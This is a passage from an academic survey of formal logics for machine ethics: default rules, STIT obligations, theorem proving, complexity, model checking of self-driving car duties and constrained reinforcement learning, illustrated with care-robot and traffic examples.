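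Real rulebooks are harder to encode. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and Arvind, 2022) starts from the problem that social, legal and ethical norms are often abstract, while a machine needs specific rules. The seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from Dennis's work on the UK Highway Code. The code contains instructions such as "be considerate to other road users", which depend on norms that it doesn't state. The code also distinguishes what drivers legally must do from what they should do.

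A language model can easily turn such sentences into formulas that look right. Checking them is harder, because two plausible translations can agree on every ordinary case. The key-worker exception gave the same results for Ms C and Ms L whether it blocked a conclusion or excluded one rule. The results differed only for an infected key worker. A good test of a translator would therefore run its rules on many awkward cases and compare the resulting duties with those that experts expect. Neither the therapy example nor the experiments on the bridge provide such a test, the latter because the judge's rules were already in code.

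In the AXAIS project, supported by the Viennese research fund WWTF, Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis aim to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can use and explain. They combine language processing with logic and reasoning from earlier cases. This combination seems promising because decisions in those cases could expose a mistranslated exception.

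A language model inside GRACE might also translate a rule perfectly and then propose an action that breaks it, which is why the guard checks the action separately. In the same report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, Broersen argued in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT could answer ethical questions without using that knowledge to govern their own behaviour. Models have changed a lot since, but the distinction still applies here.

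### The cost of finding an extension

The agent on the bridge has two moral rules, so it never has to consider more than four scenarios. Each additional rule doubles that number. Twenty rules give 1,048,576 scenarios, and forty give more than a trillion. A well-designed program doesn't test them all, but the number of extensions can also grow quickly. If a theory contains twenty unrelated conflicts like the Nixon diamond, each can be resolved in two ways, so the theory has over a million extensions.

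Testing a single scenario also requires working out what follows from it in ordinary logic, which can be slow. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, for Reiter's propositional default logic, deciding whether some extension contains a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder in the worst case than NP-complete ones, such as deciding whether a propositional formula can be true.

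The worst case may be rare in practice. Programs called SAT solvers often settle very large formulas quickly, and *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) shows how to use them for a family of logics that represent norms as pairs of conditions and results. Versions of these logics that handle conflicts are closely related to Reiter's normal default rules. Input/output logics could be used on a large scale, since a legal knowledge base called DAPRECO already uses one to encode much of the European Union's data protection law.

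Defeasible logic takes less computation because it doesn't compare rival extensions. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that the time needed for its basic propositional form grows in proportion to the size of the theory. Skipping the comparison also brings the limitation seen in the case of the twins, where the program couldn't conclude that the robot ought to save one or the other.

Even a fast logic can run badly when it is implemented as a program. The published part of the Prolog program handles a strict rule by trying to prove its premises. If the two circular rules about Ben's fall and the monitor's alarm were strict, and there were no facts about either, the program would loop forever. Horty's test for circular support rules out such reasoning by definition, but a programmer has to make the program detect the loop. A robot also needs a safe action to take if time runs out, and it must be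 able to choose that action without finishing the search.

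## Proof and verification with STIT obligations

Researchers have used STIT theories of duty mostly for checking, whereas they have built default rules into small agents that choose actions. A program can try to prove that a duty follows from a code of rules, check a planned action against the code, or work out a whole system's duties from a model of it. Most of this work uses Horty's dominance ought, ⊙[a]A, which is true when every optimal action of agent a guarantees A.

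### The hospital robots of 2020

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in Athena, a program that checks proofs step by step. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) describes a more general method, in which humans choose an ethical code and express it in a deontic logic, and a robot performs an action only if it can prove that the code permits it.

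Their example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then the future. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot 2 looks after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. Robot 1 could switch off the life support to get organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot 2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money. The overseers have four codes to choose from:

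| Code | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harsh** | ought to end life support | no rule |
| **Harsh, extended** | ought to end life support | ought to delay the painkiller |
| **Kind** | no rule | ought not to delay the painkiller |
| **Kind, extended** | ought not to end life support | ought not to delay the painkiller |

Let T stand for "the life support ends" and D for "the painkiller is late". The extended kind code is the only one that guarantees the outcome the overseers want:

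1. ⊙[1]¬T and ⊙[2]¬D (the code)
2. [1]¬T and [2]¬D (from line 1, if both robots do what they ought to do)
3. ¬T ∧ ¬D (from line 2, because whatever an agent sees to is true)

Line 2 needs its own assumption, because agents can break their duties. The plain kind code isn't enough, since it leaves robot 1 free to end the life support.

The example hardly needs Horty's logic. His theory derives duties by comparing the values of outcomes, but here the code lists the duties. The overseers, not the logic, choose the code. They already know which outcome they want, and they use the proof to find out which code leads to it.

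Athena could check a proof once somebody had found one. Lyon and van Berkel point out that the 2005 system had no search that was certain to stop, and couldn't explain why a search had failed.

### Searching for a proof or a countermodel

Lyon and van Berkel's 2024 procedure takes any formula about the choices and duties of individual agents at one moment, and it always stops. It produces a proof if the formula is true in every model, and otherwise a countermodel, a small model where the formula is false. A person or another program can check either result. Lyon and van Berkel's earlier procedure, in *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019), worked for only one agent and didn't cover duties.

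The models in the 2024 version mark at least one history as ideal for each agent and use no numerical values. If one history in a choice cell is ideal for an agent, so is every other history in that cell. ⊙[a]A is true when A holds on all of a's ideal histories.

The procedure assumes that the formula is false and follows the consequences. Here is how it proves that "ought" implies "can", ⊙[a]A → ◇[a]A:

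1. Suppose that ⊙[a]A is true and ◇[a]A is false.
2. Agent a has at least one ideal history. Call it h.
3. Since ◇[a]A is false, a's choice on h doesn't guarantee A. So there is a history k in the same choice cell where A is false.
4. Since h is ideal and k is in the same cell, k is ideal too.
5. Since ⊙[a]A is true, A is true on k, which contradicts line 3.

The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the formula can't be false.

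Without an extra check, some searches would never end, because independence requires every combination of choices to share a history, and each history the search adds can create a need for more. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, which has two agents with at most two choices each, a search for a countermodel to ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q would keep adding histories forever. Their procedure therefore stops extending a branch when a new history has the same list of relevant formulas as an earlier one. This must happen eventually because a formula has only finitely many parts.

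### Checking duties and plans

Lyon and van Berkel illustrate three uses with Yara, who has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon. The first is duty checking. Yara could walk, and walking would get her there on time. Does she have a duty to walk? The procedure finds a countermodel with four choices, three of which matter:

| Choice | Walks? | Arrives by noon? | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | yes | yes | no |
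| **2** | no | yes | yes |
| **3** | no | no | no |

In the only ideal history, Yara keeps her promise to arrive by noon but doesn't walk. So the promise doesn't create a duty to walk. If we add that walking is the only way to arrive on time, the procedure proves that she ought to walk.

The countermodel is a useful explanation, but it needs careful reading. If choice 2 means taking the bus, for example, the countermodel shows only that the premises don't rule out a bus, not that there is one. If there isn't one, the designer has left a fact out of the premises.

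The second use is compliance checking. Suppose Yara considers taking the car. The procedure finds no proof that she ought not to, so it counts the plan as compliant. This is a weak test, since Yara could take the car and still arrive late.

It also differs from Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello's requirement that a robot must prove that its action is permissible. The premises about Yara imply neither that taking the car is forbidden nor that it's permitted. A robot that needs proof of permission would leave the car alone, while a robot that needs only the absence of a prohibition could take it. The stricter rule seems better for switching off life support. For everyday tasks, it could prevent a robot from doing anything until somebody had written a permission for every action.

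The third use is to check whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. Yara has also promised to collect a parcel, but she can't do that and return the hammer on time. The procedure proves that her two duties contradict the facts. A machine should run this check first, because it could derive any duty from contradictory premises. The check doesn't resolve the conflict, because the logic doesn't rank promises.

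Lyon and van Berkel leave building and testing a theorem prover to future work. They also admit that the proofs may be longer than necessary and that only experts will find them helpful. Yara would probably prefer a plain explanation, such as "you could take the bus", to a proof.

### How hard the reasoning gets

A procedure that always stops may still take far too long. The standard measure of difficulty is the computational complexity of deciding whether a formula can be true in some model.

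Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard found in 2008 that the satisfiability problem for STIT without duties is NP-complete for one agent. Propositional satisfiability has the same worst-case complexity, though SAT solvers often settle it quickly. For several agents, the STIT problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which is provably harder. Adding duties can't make the general problem easier, because it still includes every formula without duties.

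Groups are worse. Herzig and François Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that if there are at least three agents and formulas can describe what any group of them sees to, the problem is undecidable. No program can give the right answer for every such formula, however long it runs. Schwarzentruber later identified some restricted languages that remain decidable:

| What the formulas can describe | Difficulty |
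|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Several agents, each acting individually | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Individual agents, plus everyone together | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Groups nested inside each other, with a fixed number of agents | NP-complete |
| Any group, with three or more agents | undecidable |

Nested groups would suit a chain such as "the robot", "the robot and the nurse" and "the robot, the nurse and the doctor". But a designer couldn't also describe what the nurse and the doctor do together, without the robot.

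Adding time to the logic also complicates automated proof. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) gives a complete set of axioms for duties combined with past and future. With complete axioms, a program can eventually prove every valid formula, but it may run forever on an invalid one. Whether any procedure avoids this problem is an open question for various logics of this kind.

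These results concern reasoning about all possible models. Checking a formula in one finite model is much easier. If the designer supplies a complete model of the robot, the nurse and the doctor at one moment, a program can go through the histories and work out what any group of them brings about. So a designer can still check group action in particular systems, even though the undecidability result means that no program can answer every general question about groups.

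### The duties of a self-driving car

*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applies this kind of model checking to self-driving cars. Engineers already check designs with temporal logics, which can express that a car will eventually change lanes. Horty's logic can also express that the car is able to change lanes, that it sees to it that it does, or that it ought to.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas combine these operators with a temporal logic, so an obligation can apply to driving behavior over time, such as never changing lanes recklessly.

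Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the language on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposed rules for avoiding collisions. RSS requires a car to avoid aggressive driving but permits it to drive assertively, since a car that always gives way might never get through a busy junction. They formalised some of these rules, including the permission to drive assertively, and deduced from them that a car is allowed to help bring about an accident.

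The two robots that tipped over the vase show how a gap like this can arise in STIT. If a rule forbids each car to see to it that there is a crash, two cars can cause one together without either breaking the rule. A better rule would forbid each car to create the danger of a crash.

The model checker instead determines whether the car has a given duty at all. It takes as input a model of the car's controller, the software that chooses the car's movements. The model lists the possible states, the transitions between them and a weight for each transition. These weights determine how good each history is, and the duties then follow from Horty's definition.

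A small invented example shows how this works. A car is stuck behind a lorry, and the model treats the rest of the traffic as chance. Each action can lead to better or worse histories:

| Action | Worst value | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay behind the lorry** | 5 | 8 |
| **Wait for a gap, then overtake** | 9 | 10 |
| **Cut in** | 2 | 10 |

Because chance events don't count as states, we compare one action's worst history with the other's best. Waiting for a gap dominates staying behind the lorry, because waiting is worth at least 9 and staying is worth at most 8. Waiting doesn't dominate cutting in, which might be worth 10. Waiting and cutting in are therefore both optimal, and the car has no duty to refrain from cutting in.

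If we reduce the best value of cutting in to 9, waiting for a gap dominates it and the duty follows. A designer who expected this duty would learn from the first result that the weights were wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare correcting the weights to reward shaping, where engineers adjust the rewards of a learning system until it behaves as they want. To get the duty, a designer has to value the best outcome of a reckless manoeuvre no higher than the worst outcome of a careful one.

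Even if the checker confirms that the car ought not to cut in, the controller might still choose a bad action, because the weights determine only what the car ought to do. Proving that the car complies requires separately checking the actions the controller chooses.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the checker and ran it on a highway-driving controller from the engineering literature. Their earlier conference paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer 2020), proposed checking duties in this way, but its algorithm couldn't handle duties that depend on a condition. The 2021 version can, which matters because many driving duties apply only in certain situations, such as when the car ahead brakes.

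They also study how duties carry over from one moment to the next. If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, it seems you ought to go tomorrow. A controller that plans one step at a time needs conditions that guarantee this, or it could put off a duty until it is too late.

### Learning within a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) go beyond checking and look for behaviour that satisfies a duty. Their example is a home-care robot that earns rewards for quickly reminding someone to take their medicine, helping them shower and making breakfast. The fastest order might break social rules, such as the rule that breakfast usually follows the shower. Writing all these rules into the rewards is difficult, so Makarova and Abbas keep the rules separate.

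They model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the states the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for entering a state. A policy picks one action for every state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less.

The duty is a requirement on probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, stay out of the hazard until you reach the goal". Makarova and Abbas take it from a version of Horty's logic in which the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value, rather than those that no other action dominates.

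The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the requirement. It then goes through the states one at a time:

1. It calculates the value of the current policy, and the probability of success from each state.
2. For each action available in the state, it calculates the probability of success if the robot takes that action once and then follows the current policy.
3. It discards the actions whose probability of success is below the required level. (If success is already impossible from that state, it keeps them all.)
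4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest value, if that improves the policy.
5. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy satisfies the requirement and is locally optimal, meaning that no change to the action in a single state would increase the value without breaking the requirement. A policy that differs in several states might still be much better.

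The first half of this guarantee looks doubtful, because the published algorithm tests each state separately, while the requirement concerns the probability of success from the start. Suppose a care robot must get Ann her medicine with probability at least 0.5. Half the time the lift is broken and the robot fails. Otherwise it can take a slow corridor that always leads to Ann, or a faster one that earns more reward but leads to her only half the time. Taking the slow corridor gives a 0.5 chance of success from the start, which meets the requirement. But when the robot reaches the choice of corridor, the faster one also has a 0.5 chance of success, so it passes the test and the robot switches to it, which lowers the chance of success from the start to 0.25.

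A simple repair would be to recalculate the probability from the start before accepting any change. Makarova and Abbas also check the final policy against the requirement in their experiments, and a designer should keep that check.

The experiments are very small, with one problem of four states and another of six. This made it possible to find the best policy by trying them all:

| Problem | Requirement | Best possible value | Value reached |
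|---|---|---|---|
| **Four states** | reach state 3, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| **Four states** | reach state 2 without visiting state 3, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| **Six states** | reach state 2, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |

In the third test, the algorithm got stuck on a policy worth a third of the best one. It also got stuck on the six-state problem when the requirement was to avoid a hazard until reaching a goal. Letting it sometimes pick a permitted action at random helped, but even at the best setting it found the best policy for the hazard problem in only 42 of 100 runs. Each test took less than a fifth of a second, but the tests don't show how the method would perform in a real home.

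STIT plays a surprisingly small role here, and Makarova and Abbas say that their main proof doesn't use it. In Horty's theory, duties follow from the values of outcomes, so their constraint should come from a second, hidden set of rewards. But the designer supplies the constraint directly, without specifying those rewards. Makarova and Abbas note that this seems to make the hidden rewards unnecessary, which contradicts the theory's basic idea. The model also treats other agents as chance events, so it can't represent duties shared with a nurse.

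Still, an agent using this method can follow a rule about how much risk to accept, whereas Dargasz's agent with learned default rules didn't adjust its choices when the chance of drowning changed. Someone has to choose the 0.85, though. Makarova and Abbas suggest that engineers can often base such numbers on how frequently components fail, but this works better for the risk of a lift failing than for the risk of insulting someone.

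### Valid proofs from bad premises

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. Lyon and van Berkel describe two cyclists riding towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, and British law requires them to keep left. It follows that if both do their duty, they won't collide.

Suppose we use the same code for a delivery robot in France, where traffic keeps right. The program can still prove that the robot ought to keep left, and can verify that it does. The proof is correct, but the robot then meets an oncoming cyclist head-on, because the code was written for a country where traffic keeps left.

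The model can also be wrong when the code is right. If it assumes that the robot can always stop within two metres, a proof that the robot never hits anyone doesn't cover a wet road. More proofs won't reveal the error, because they rely on the same model. Engineers have to test the assumption by braking the robot on a wet road.

Proof can help people find bad rules, though, by showing consequences that the rules' writers didn't foresee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the logic to establish what the RSS rules permit, but they had to recognise for themselves that the rules shouldn't permit it.

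## Combining rules that have exceptions with a logic of agency

The care robot needs to know which of Yara's two promises takes priority and who has to help Ben. A prover for STIT obligations can show that the promises conflict, but not which one takes priority. Default rules can determine that, but a conclusion such as "Ben gets help" doesn't specify who has to help him.

### Ben's fall in both logics

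The robot can't both bring Ann her medicine at noon and help Ben, though a nurse could help him instead. As before, H stands for "Ben gets help", r for the robot and n for the nurse. Let M stand for "Ann gets her medicine at noon". The simplest combination puts STIT formulas inside default rules:

- W = {Noon, Fallen, ¬([r]M ∧ [r]H)}
- d1: Noon ⇒ [r]M
- d2: Fallen ⇒ [r]H
- d1 < d2

Given W, [r]H entails ¬[r]M, so d2 defeats d1 and the only proper scenario is {d2}. This gives O[r]H, which means the robot ought to see to it that Ben gets help.

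OH should follow too, but in ordinary propositional logic [r]H and H are unrelated letters. Horty's definitions all use the symbol ⊢, so the designer can read it as "follows in STIT logic", where [r]H entails H. But every test of a scenario then becomes a problem in STIT logic, and these problems get much harder with several agents.

Suppose Ben tells the robot to leave him alone. The designer can add d3: Refuses ⇒ Out(d2), which excludes the rule about helping him. The proper scenario is then {d1, d3}, and Ann gets her medicine. If Ben has hit his head and is confused, a further rule can exclude d3.

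Exclusion only removes the duty, though, so on a day when Ann needs nothing, the robot would be free to pick Ben up against his will. If his refusal should forbid that, the designer also needs d4: Refuses ⇒ ¬[r]H. This rule leaves the nurse free to help him, which is fine if Ben just dislikes robots, but not if he wants everyone to leave him alone.

### Three versions of the duty to Ben

Without the refusal, the result depends on how the designer writes the conclusion of d2:

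| Conclusion of d2 | Proper scenario | Robot's duty | Nurse's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** (Ben gets help) | {d1, d2} | bring the medicine | none |
| **[r]H** (the robot sees to it) | {d2} | help Ben | none |
| **[r]H ∨ [n]H** (one of them sees to it) | {d1, d2} | bring the medicine | help Ben |

In the first row, Ben's getting help doesn't conflict with the robot's trip to Ann, so both rules are binding even though d2 has higher priority. The robot walks past Ben, and nobody in particular has a duty to help him.

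The third row looks better but is just as dangerous. The robot brings the medicine instead of helping Ben, so the nurse must be helping him. The theory therefore gives her a duty to help, although no rule assigned her the job and nothing in W indicates that she knows about the fall. The same wishful thinking left Max in the canal when there was no taxi. If W contains ¬[n]H because the nurse is off duty, d2 defeats d1 and the robot goes to Ben.

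When the robot doesn't know where the nurse is, the designer could add a default that she isn't coming and rank it above d1. Under Horty's revised definition of defeat, the robot then goes to Ben. But Horty's theory makes everything in the extension obligatory, so the nurse would have a duty not to help. To avoid this, the designer has to keep predictions separate from duties, for example by working out the predictions first, adding them to W as facts, and not counting anything W entails as a duty.

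The conclusions also depend on the choice of STIT operator. Suppose the nurse has reached Ben, so it is settled that he gets help. Under Chellas stit, [r]H is then trivially true, because H holds whatever the robot chooses. If W still contains ¬([r]M ∧ [r]H), it follows that the robot doesn't bring the medicine.

If we use deliberative stit in all the formulas, the robot can no longer see to it that Ben gets help, so the conclusion of d2 contradicts the facts. A contradiction entails everything, including that the robot doesn't bring the medicine, so under the simple definition of defeat, d2 still defeats d1. In both versions, the robot does nothing while the nurse helps Ben. The revised definition solves the problem for deliberative stit, but it may be easier to change the condition of d2 to "Ben has fallen and nobody is helping him yet".

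### Duties from rules and duties from values

So far STIT has only described who does what, while the default rules have supplied the duties. Horty's STIT theory has its own account of duty, which compares the values of outcomes. Here are some invented values for the same case:

| | Nurse goes to Ben | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes to Ann** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot goes to Ben** | 6 | 6 |

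For the robot, going to Ann is better if the nurse goes to Ben and worse if she doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, so under the dominance ought the robot has no duty to go to either Ann or Ben. The default theory with [r]H gave the robot a duty to help Ben, while the version with the disjunction gave it a duty to go to Ann, as it does in the single best history in the table.

This match arises because an extension describes what happens when the binding rules are obeyed, so an obligation taken from it works much like one taken from the best histories. Putting [r]M inside such an obligation gives O[r]M, the Meinong-Chisholm form that Horty rejected because it made gambling obligatory. In this example, the robot gambles on what the nurse will do.

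The dominance ought avoids the gamble, but it contains no rules that could be excluded, so the designer has to change the values in the table when Ben refuses help.

One way to combine the two theories would be to remove any excluded rules, then rank histories by the rules they obey. A history that obeys d2 would rank above one that doesn't, and d1 would break ties. We could then compare actions by dominance. If d2 requires the robot itself to help Ben, going to Ben dominates. If d2 requires only that Ben gets help, neither action dominates, so the robot at least has no duty to gamble on the nurse. If Ben refuses, d2 is excluded and going to Ann dominates.

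This sketch doesn't cover rules that trigger each other. The values also no longer explain where the duties come from, because they just restate the designer's ranking.

### Sergot's imperatives and arguments about values

According to Fisher and colleagues, Sergot's talk at the 2016 seminar covered "value-based argumentation and prioritised defeasible conditional imperatives". In the second phrase, an imperative is a command, such as "help Ben". It is conditional if it applies only in some circumstances, defeasible if it has exceptions, and prioritised if it has a rank. Sergot has kept working on the subject, and gave a lecture called "Defeasible conditional imperatives" at a logic congress in Toruń in September 2025.

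Hansen also starts from the idea that when commands conflict, we can expect an agent only to follow as many as it consistently can. His method takes commands in order of rank. In the robot's case, it keeps "if Ben has fallen, see to it that he gets help" and drops the command about the medicine. But if the first command requires only that Ben gets help, the method keeps both, and the robot again relies on the nurse. So that problem isn't specific to Horty's definitions.

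Value-based argumentation deals with where the ranks come from. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* gives a template for moral arguments: in these circumstances, we should do this action, because it will bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal that promotes a value. An opponent can then use seventeen critical questions to attack the argument, for example by asking whether the action has a side effect that harms another value.

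The main example involves two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to go in. One philosopher argued that Hal may take it but should compensate her. Another replied that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he had no money, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that he can't be obliged to pay even when he can.

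Atkinson and Bench-Capon model this with states and transitions. A state records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. A transition is a joint action, with one part for each person, and its label shows whose values it promotes or harms. If Hal takes the insulin and neither of them has money, Carla dies, which gives an argument against taking it. If Carla has money, she can buy more in time.

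This comes closer to combining agency with exceptions than it first appears. The model names each agent's actions, as Horty and Pacuit's action types do. It also allows some combinations of actions to be impossible, as Sergot wanted for robots in a doorway. It has no STIT operators, but one could define them, since each agent's part of a joint action works like a choice cell. One of the critical questions is whether the other agent is guaranteed to do its part, which is what the wishful robot should have asked.

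*Value-based Argumentation*, by the same two researchers, explains how to settle conflicts between arguments. Each audience ranks the values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking one. Suppose one argument supports lifting Ben for his safety, and another supports leaving him alone to respect his autonomy. The robot lifts him if the audience ranks safety higher, but leaves him and goes to Ann if it ranks autonomy higher.

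Arguments and default rules are also formally linked. In *Prioritised Default Logic as Rational Argumentation*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues translate Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic into a system of arguments and prove that the justified arguments have the same conclusions as the logic's extensions. A designer could therefore plausibly move between the two formats. But Brewka's logic differs from Horty's, so the proof doesn't automatically cover the robot's rules.

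### STIT and exceptions in one thesis

van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, studies both halves of the problem. The first part of this thesis extends STIT to cover choices and obligations over time, and analyses ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can". The third part concerns norms with exceptions, and uses arguments to explain to an agent why a norm does or doesn't apply.

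The first part uses STIT logic, while the explanations in the third part are based on constrained input/output logic, which treats norms as rules rather than as formulas about choices. Combining the two would be useful for the care robot. If Ann complains that her medicine is late, the robot should be able to explain both that Ben's fall overrode her claim and that nobody else was available to help him.

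The middle part of the thesis develops a logic of obligations about instruments, meaning actions that serve as means to an end, and applies it to a theory from Sanskrit philosophy. This addresses another gap, since Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program lacked this kind of reasoning in the vaccine passport case.

### Proofs that carry their exceptions

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) builds the exceptions into the proofs. Each step carries two sets of formulas, those the premises must entail and those they must not. The paper's example is a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The second set contains "it is night", so the step fails if the premises entail this.

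The robot's proof that it ought to help Ben would include the note "unless he refuses". Such notes make clear which new facts would overturn the conclusion. Whenever the robot learned something, it could recheck the notes instead of searching through whole scenarios again.

Their logic also gives an answer in some cases where Reiter's gives none. Suppose three robots share a lift. Robot 1 takes it unless robot 2 does, robot 2 takes it unless robot 3 does, and robot 3 takes it unless robot 1 does. Reiter's definition gives no extension here. Piazza and Sabatini use Witold Łukaszewicz's definition, under which a rule can't apply if it would undermine a rule already in use. This gives three extensions, each with one robot in the lift.

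Piazza and Sabatini's system deliberately has no modal operators, so it could only represent "the robot sees to it that Ben gets help" as a single letter. The designer would have to add the connection between that letter and "Ben gets help" by hand. Piazza and Sabatini present their work as developing Horty's link between norms and defaults, and it does improve the proofs, but it adds no account of agency.

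### Other logics on the same case

Schloss Dagstuhl's summary of the seminar suggests collecting moral dilemmas from the literature as benchmarks for formal systems. The care robot example is too simple to be a good benchmark, but it shows how the competing approaches differ. To keep the comparison fair, m and h again stand for the robot's own actions: bringing the medicine and helping Ben.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, writes a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x is obligatory". The constrained version handles conflicts by finding the largest sets of norms whose results are consistent with the facts, and accepting only what follows from every such set. The robot's norms are (Noon, m) and (Fallen, h). It can't obey both, so each largest set contains only one of them, and the only resulting obligation is to do m or h. Ranking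 the two norms requires a version extended with priorities.

A second family of logics ranks possible worlds from better to worse. *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, by Prakken and Sergot, uses them for duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. These logics handle violations well but exceptions badly. In Horty's example, you shouldn't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you should. On the usual definition, it follows that you shouldn't be served asparagus, because the best worlds contain no eating with fingers and so can't contain asparagus.

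*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) solves this by ranking worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. Eating asparagus with your fingers doesn't count as a violation, because the more specific rule overrides the general one. So a world with asparagus can be as good as one without, though it is less normal. The general rule still holds because we judge it by the most normal worlds, where nobody serves asparagus. The robot needed a similar separation between what is normal and what is good when its prediction about the nurse turned into a duty.

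In Parent's logic, one rule is an exception to another only if its condition is more specific. If the rules are "bring the medicine" and "if Ben has fallen, help him", the second is more specific, so the robot helps Ben. If the first rule is instead "if it is noon, bring the medicine", neither condition is more specific, and both duties hold even though the robot can't perform both. The wording of Ann's rule shouldn't matter this much. Parent leaves priorities between obligations to future work, and describes this as the main extension to make.

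In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) give each norm a weight and look for the decision that breaks norms with the lowest total weight. "Doxastic" means that the logic also covers beliefs. In their example, an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. The car ought to move right (weight 1), but it ought not to if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and its beliefs leave open whether one is. In the worst case, moving right breaks a norm of weight 2, while staying put breaks only the norm of weight 1. The car decides based on the worst case, so it stays put.

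This caution also works well for the care robot. Suppose the rule about Ben is "if Ben has fallen and the nurse isn't helping him, help him", with weight 2, and the rule about Ann's medicine has weight 1. If the robot can't tell where the nurse is, it goes to Ben, because going to Ann might break the rule with weight 2, while going to Ben could break only the rule with weight 1.

The weights add up, however. Suppose Ann and two other patients are waiting for medicine, and each delay has weight 1. Going to Ben then has a total penalty of 3, and leaving him on the floor has a penalty of at most 2, so the robot leaves him there. In Horty's logic, separate rules that d2 outranks can't defeat it, however many patients are waiting.

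| Approach | What decides between Ann and Ben | Robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Horty's default logic** | priority order | help Ben |
| **Constrained input/output logic** | nothing | do one or the other |
| **Parent** | more specific condition | help Ben, or both, depending on the wording |
| **Engesser and Ciabattoni** | total weight of broken norms | help Ben, unless enough patients are waiting |
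| **Value-based argumentation** | audience's ranking of values | depends on the audience |

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's approach, a program can, under certain conditions, quickly translate the choice into a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. The main condition is that the norms depend on what the agent believes, so the rule about the cyclist would become "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Engesser and Ciabattoni haven't yet implemented the translation. Obligations also apply only to simple statements, so the approach can't directly express a duty for the robot or the nurse to help Ben.

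### Are these logics neutral between moral theories?

Fisher and colleagues describe these logics as open to competing moral theories. In particular, they say that the logics, unlike some decision theories, don't commit a designer to consequentialism, the view that only the results of actions matter.

Default logic is neutral on how much Ben's refusal should count. Somebody who thinks that a competent adult's refusal is always decisive can write d3 and d4 and protect them from exclusion. Somebody who cares only about Ben's welfare can leave them out. A utilitarian can write a single rule, "do whatever produces the most happiness", and have another program calculate which action that is.

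The framework is less neutral about the structure of duty. Horty's two accounts of obligation both exclude the consequentialists in Nair's wedding example, and choosing between them means taking a position on whether real moral dilemmas exist. Piazza and Sabatini also take a position, rejecting the skeptical approach because it would discard too many obligations.

The STIT operators that describe choices are close to neutral between moral theories, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree about what the robot's choice guarantees, but the dominance ought is not. Van Berkel describes Horty's theory as "dominance act utilitarianism". Horty replies that a broken promise can lower the value of a history, but Fisher and colleagues warn about this kind of move. If we build enough into the word "consequence", we can turn any theory into a consequentialist one, but the result is then not much use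 for programming a machine.

Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that adding up violations takes "a sort of utilitarian perspective". Someone who objects to this could avoid it by giving Ben's rule a weight greater than all the medicine rules combined. That always works for a fixed list of norms, but somebody has to recheck the weights whenever the hospital adds one.

Value-based argumentation has moral commitments as well. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016) use the fable of the ant who refuses to feed a starving grasshopper. They cite the principle that nobody may rank their own minor values above more important values of other people, which would forbid the ant from putting its pleasure above the grasshopper's life. This is a plausible moral principle, but an egoist would reject it. They also place their approach in the tradition of Aristotle's virtue ethics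 rather than consequentialism or duty-based theories.

So the claim of neutrality is roughly right about which duty takes priority, but wrong about what duties are like. The neutral part is still useful because people who disagree about Ben's refusal can share the same facts and most of the same rules, and find the one rule they disagree about. A hospital can change that rule without replacing the robot's reasoning program, and an inspector can check that the hospital made the change.

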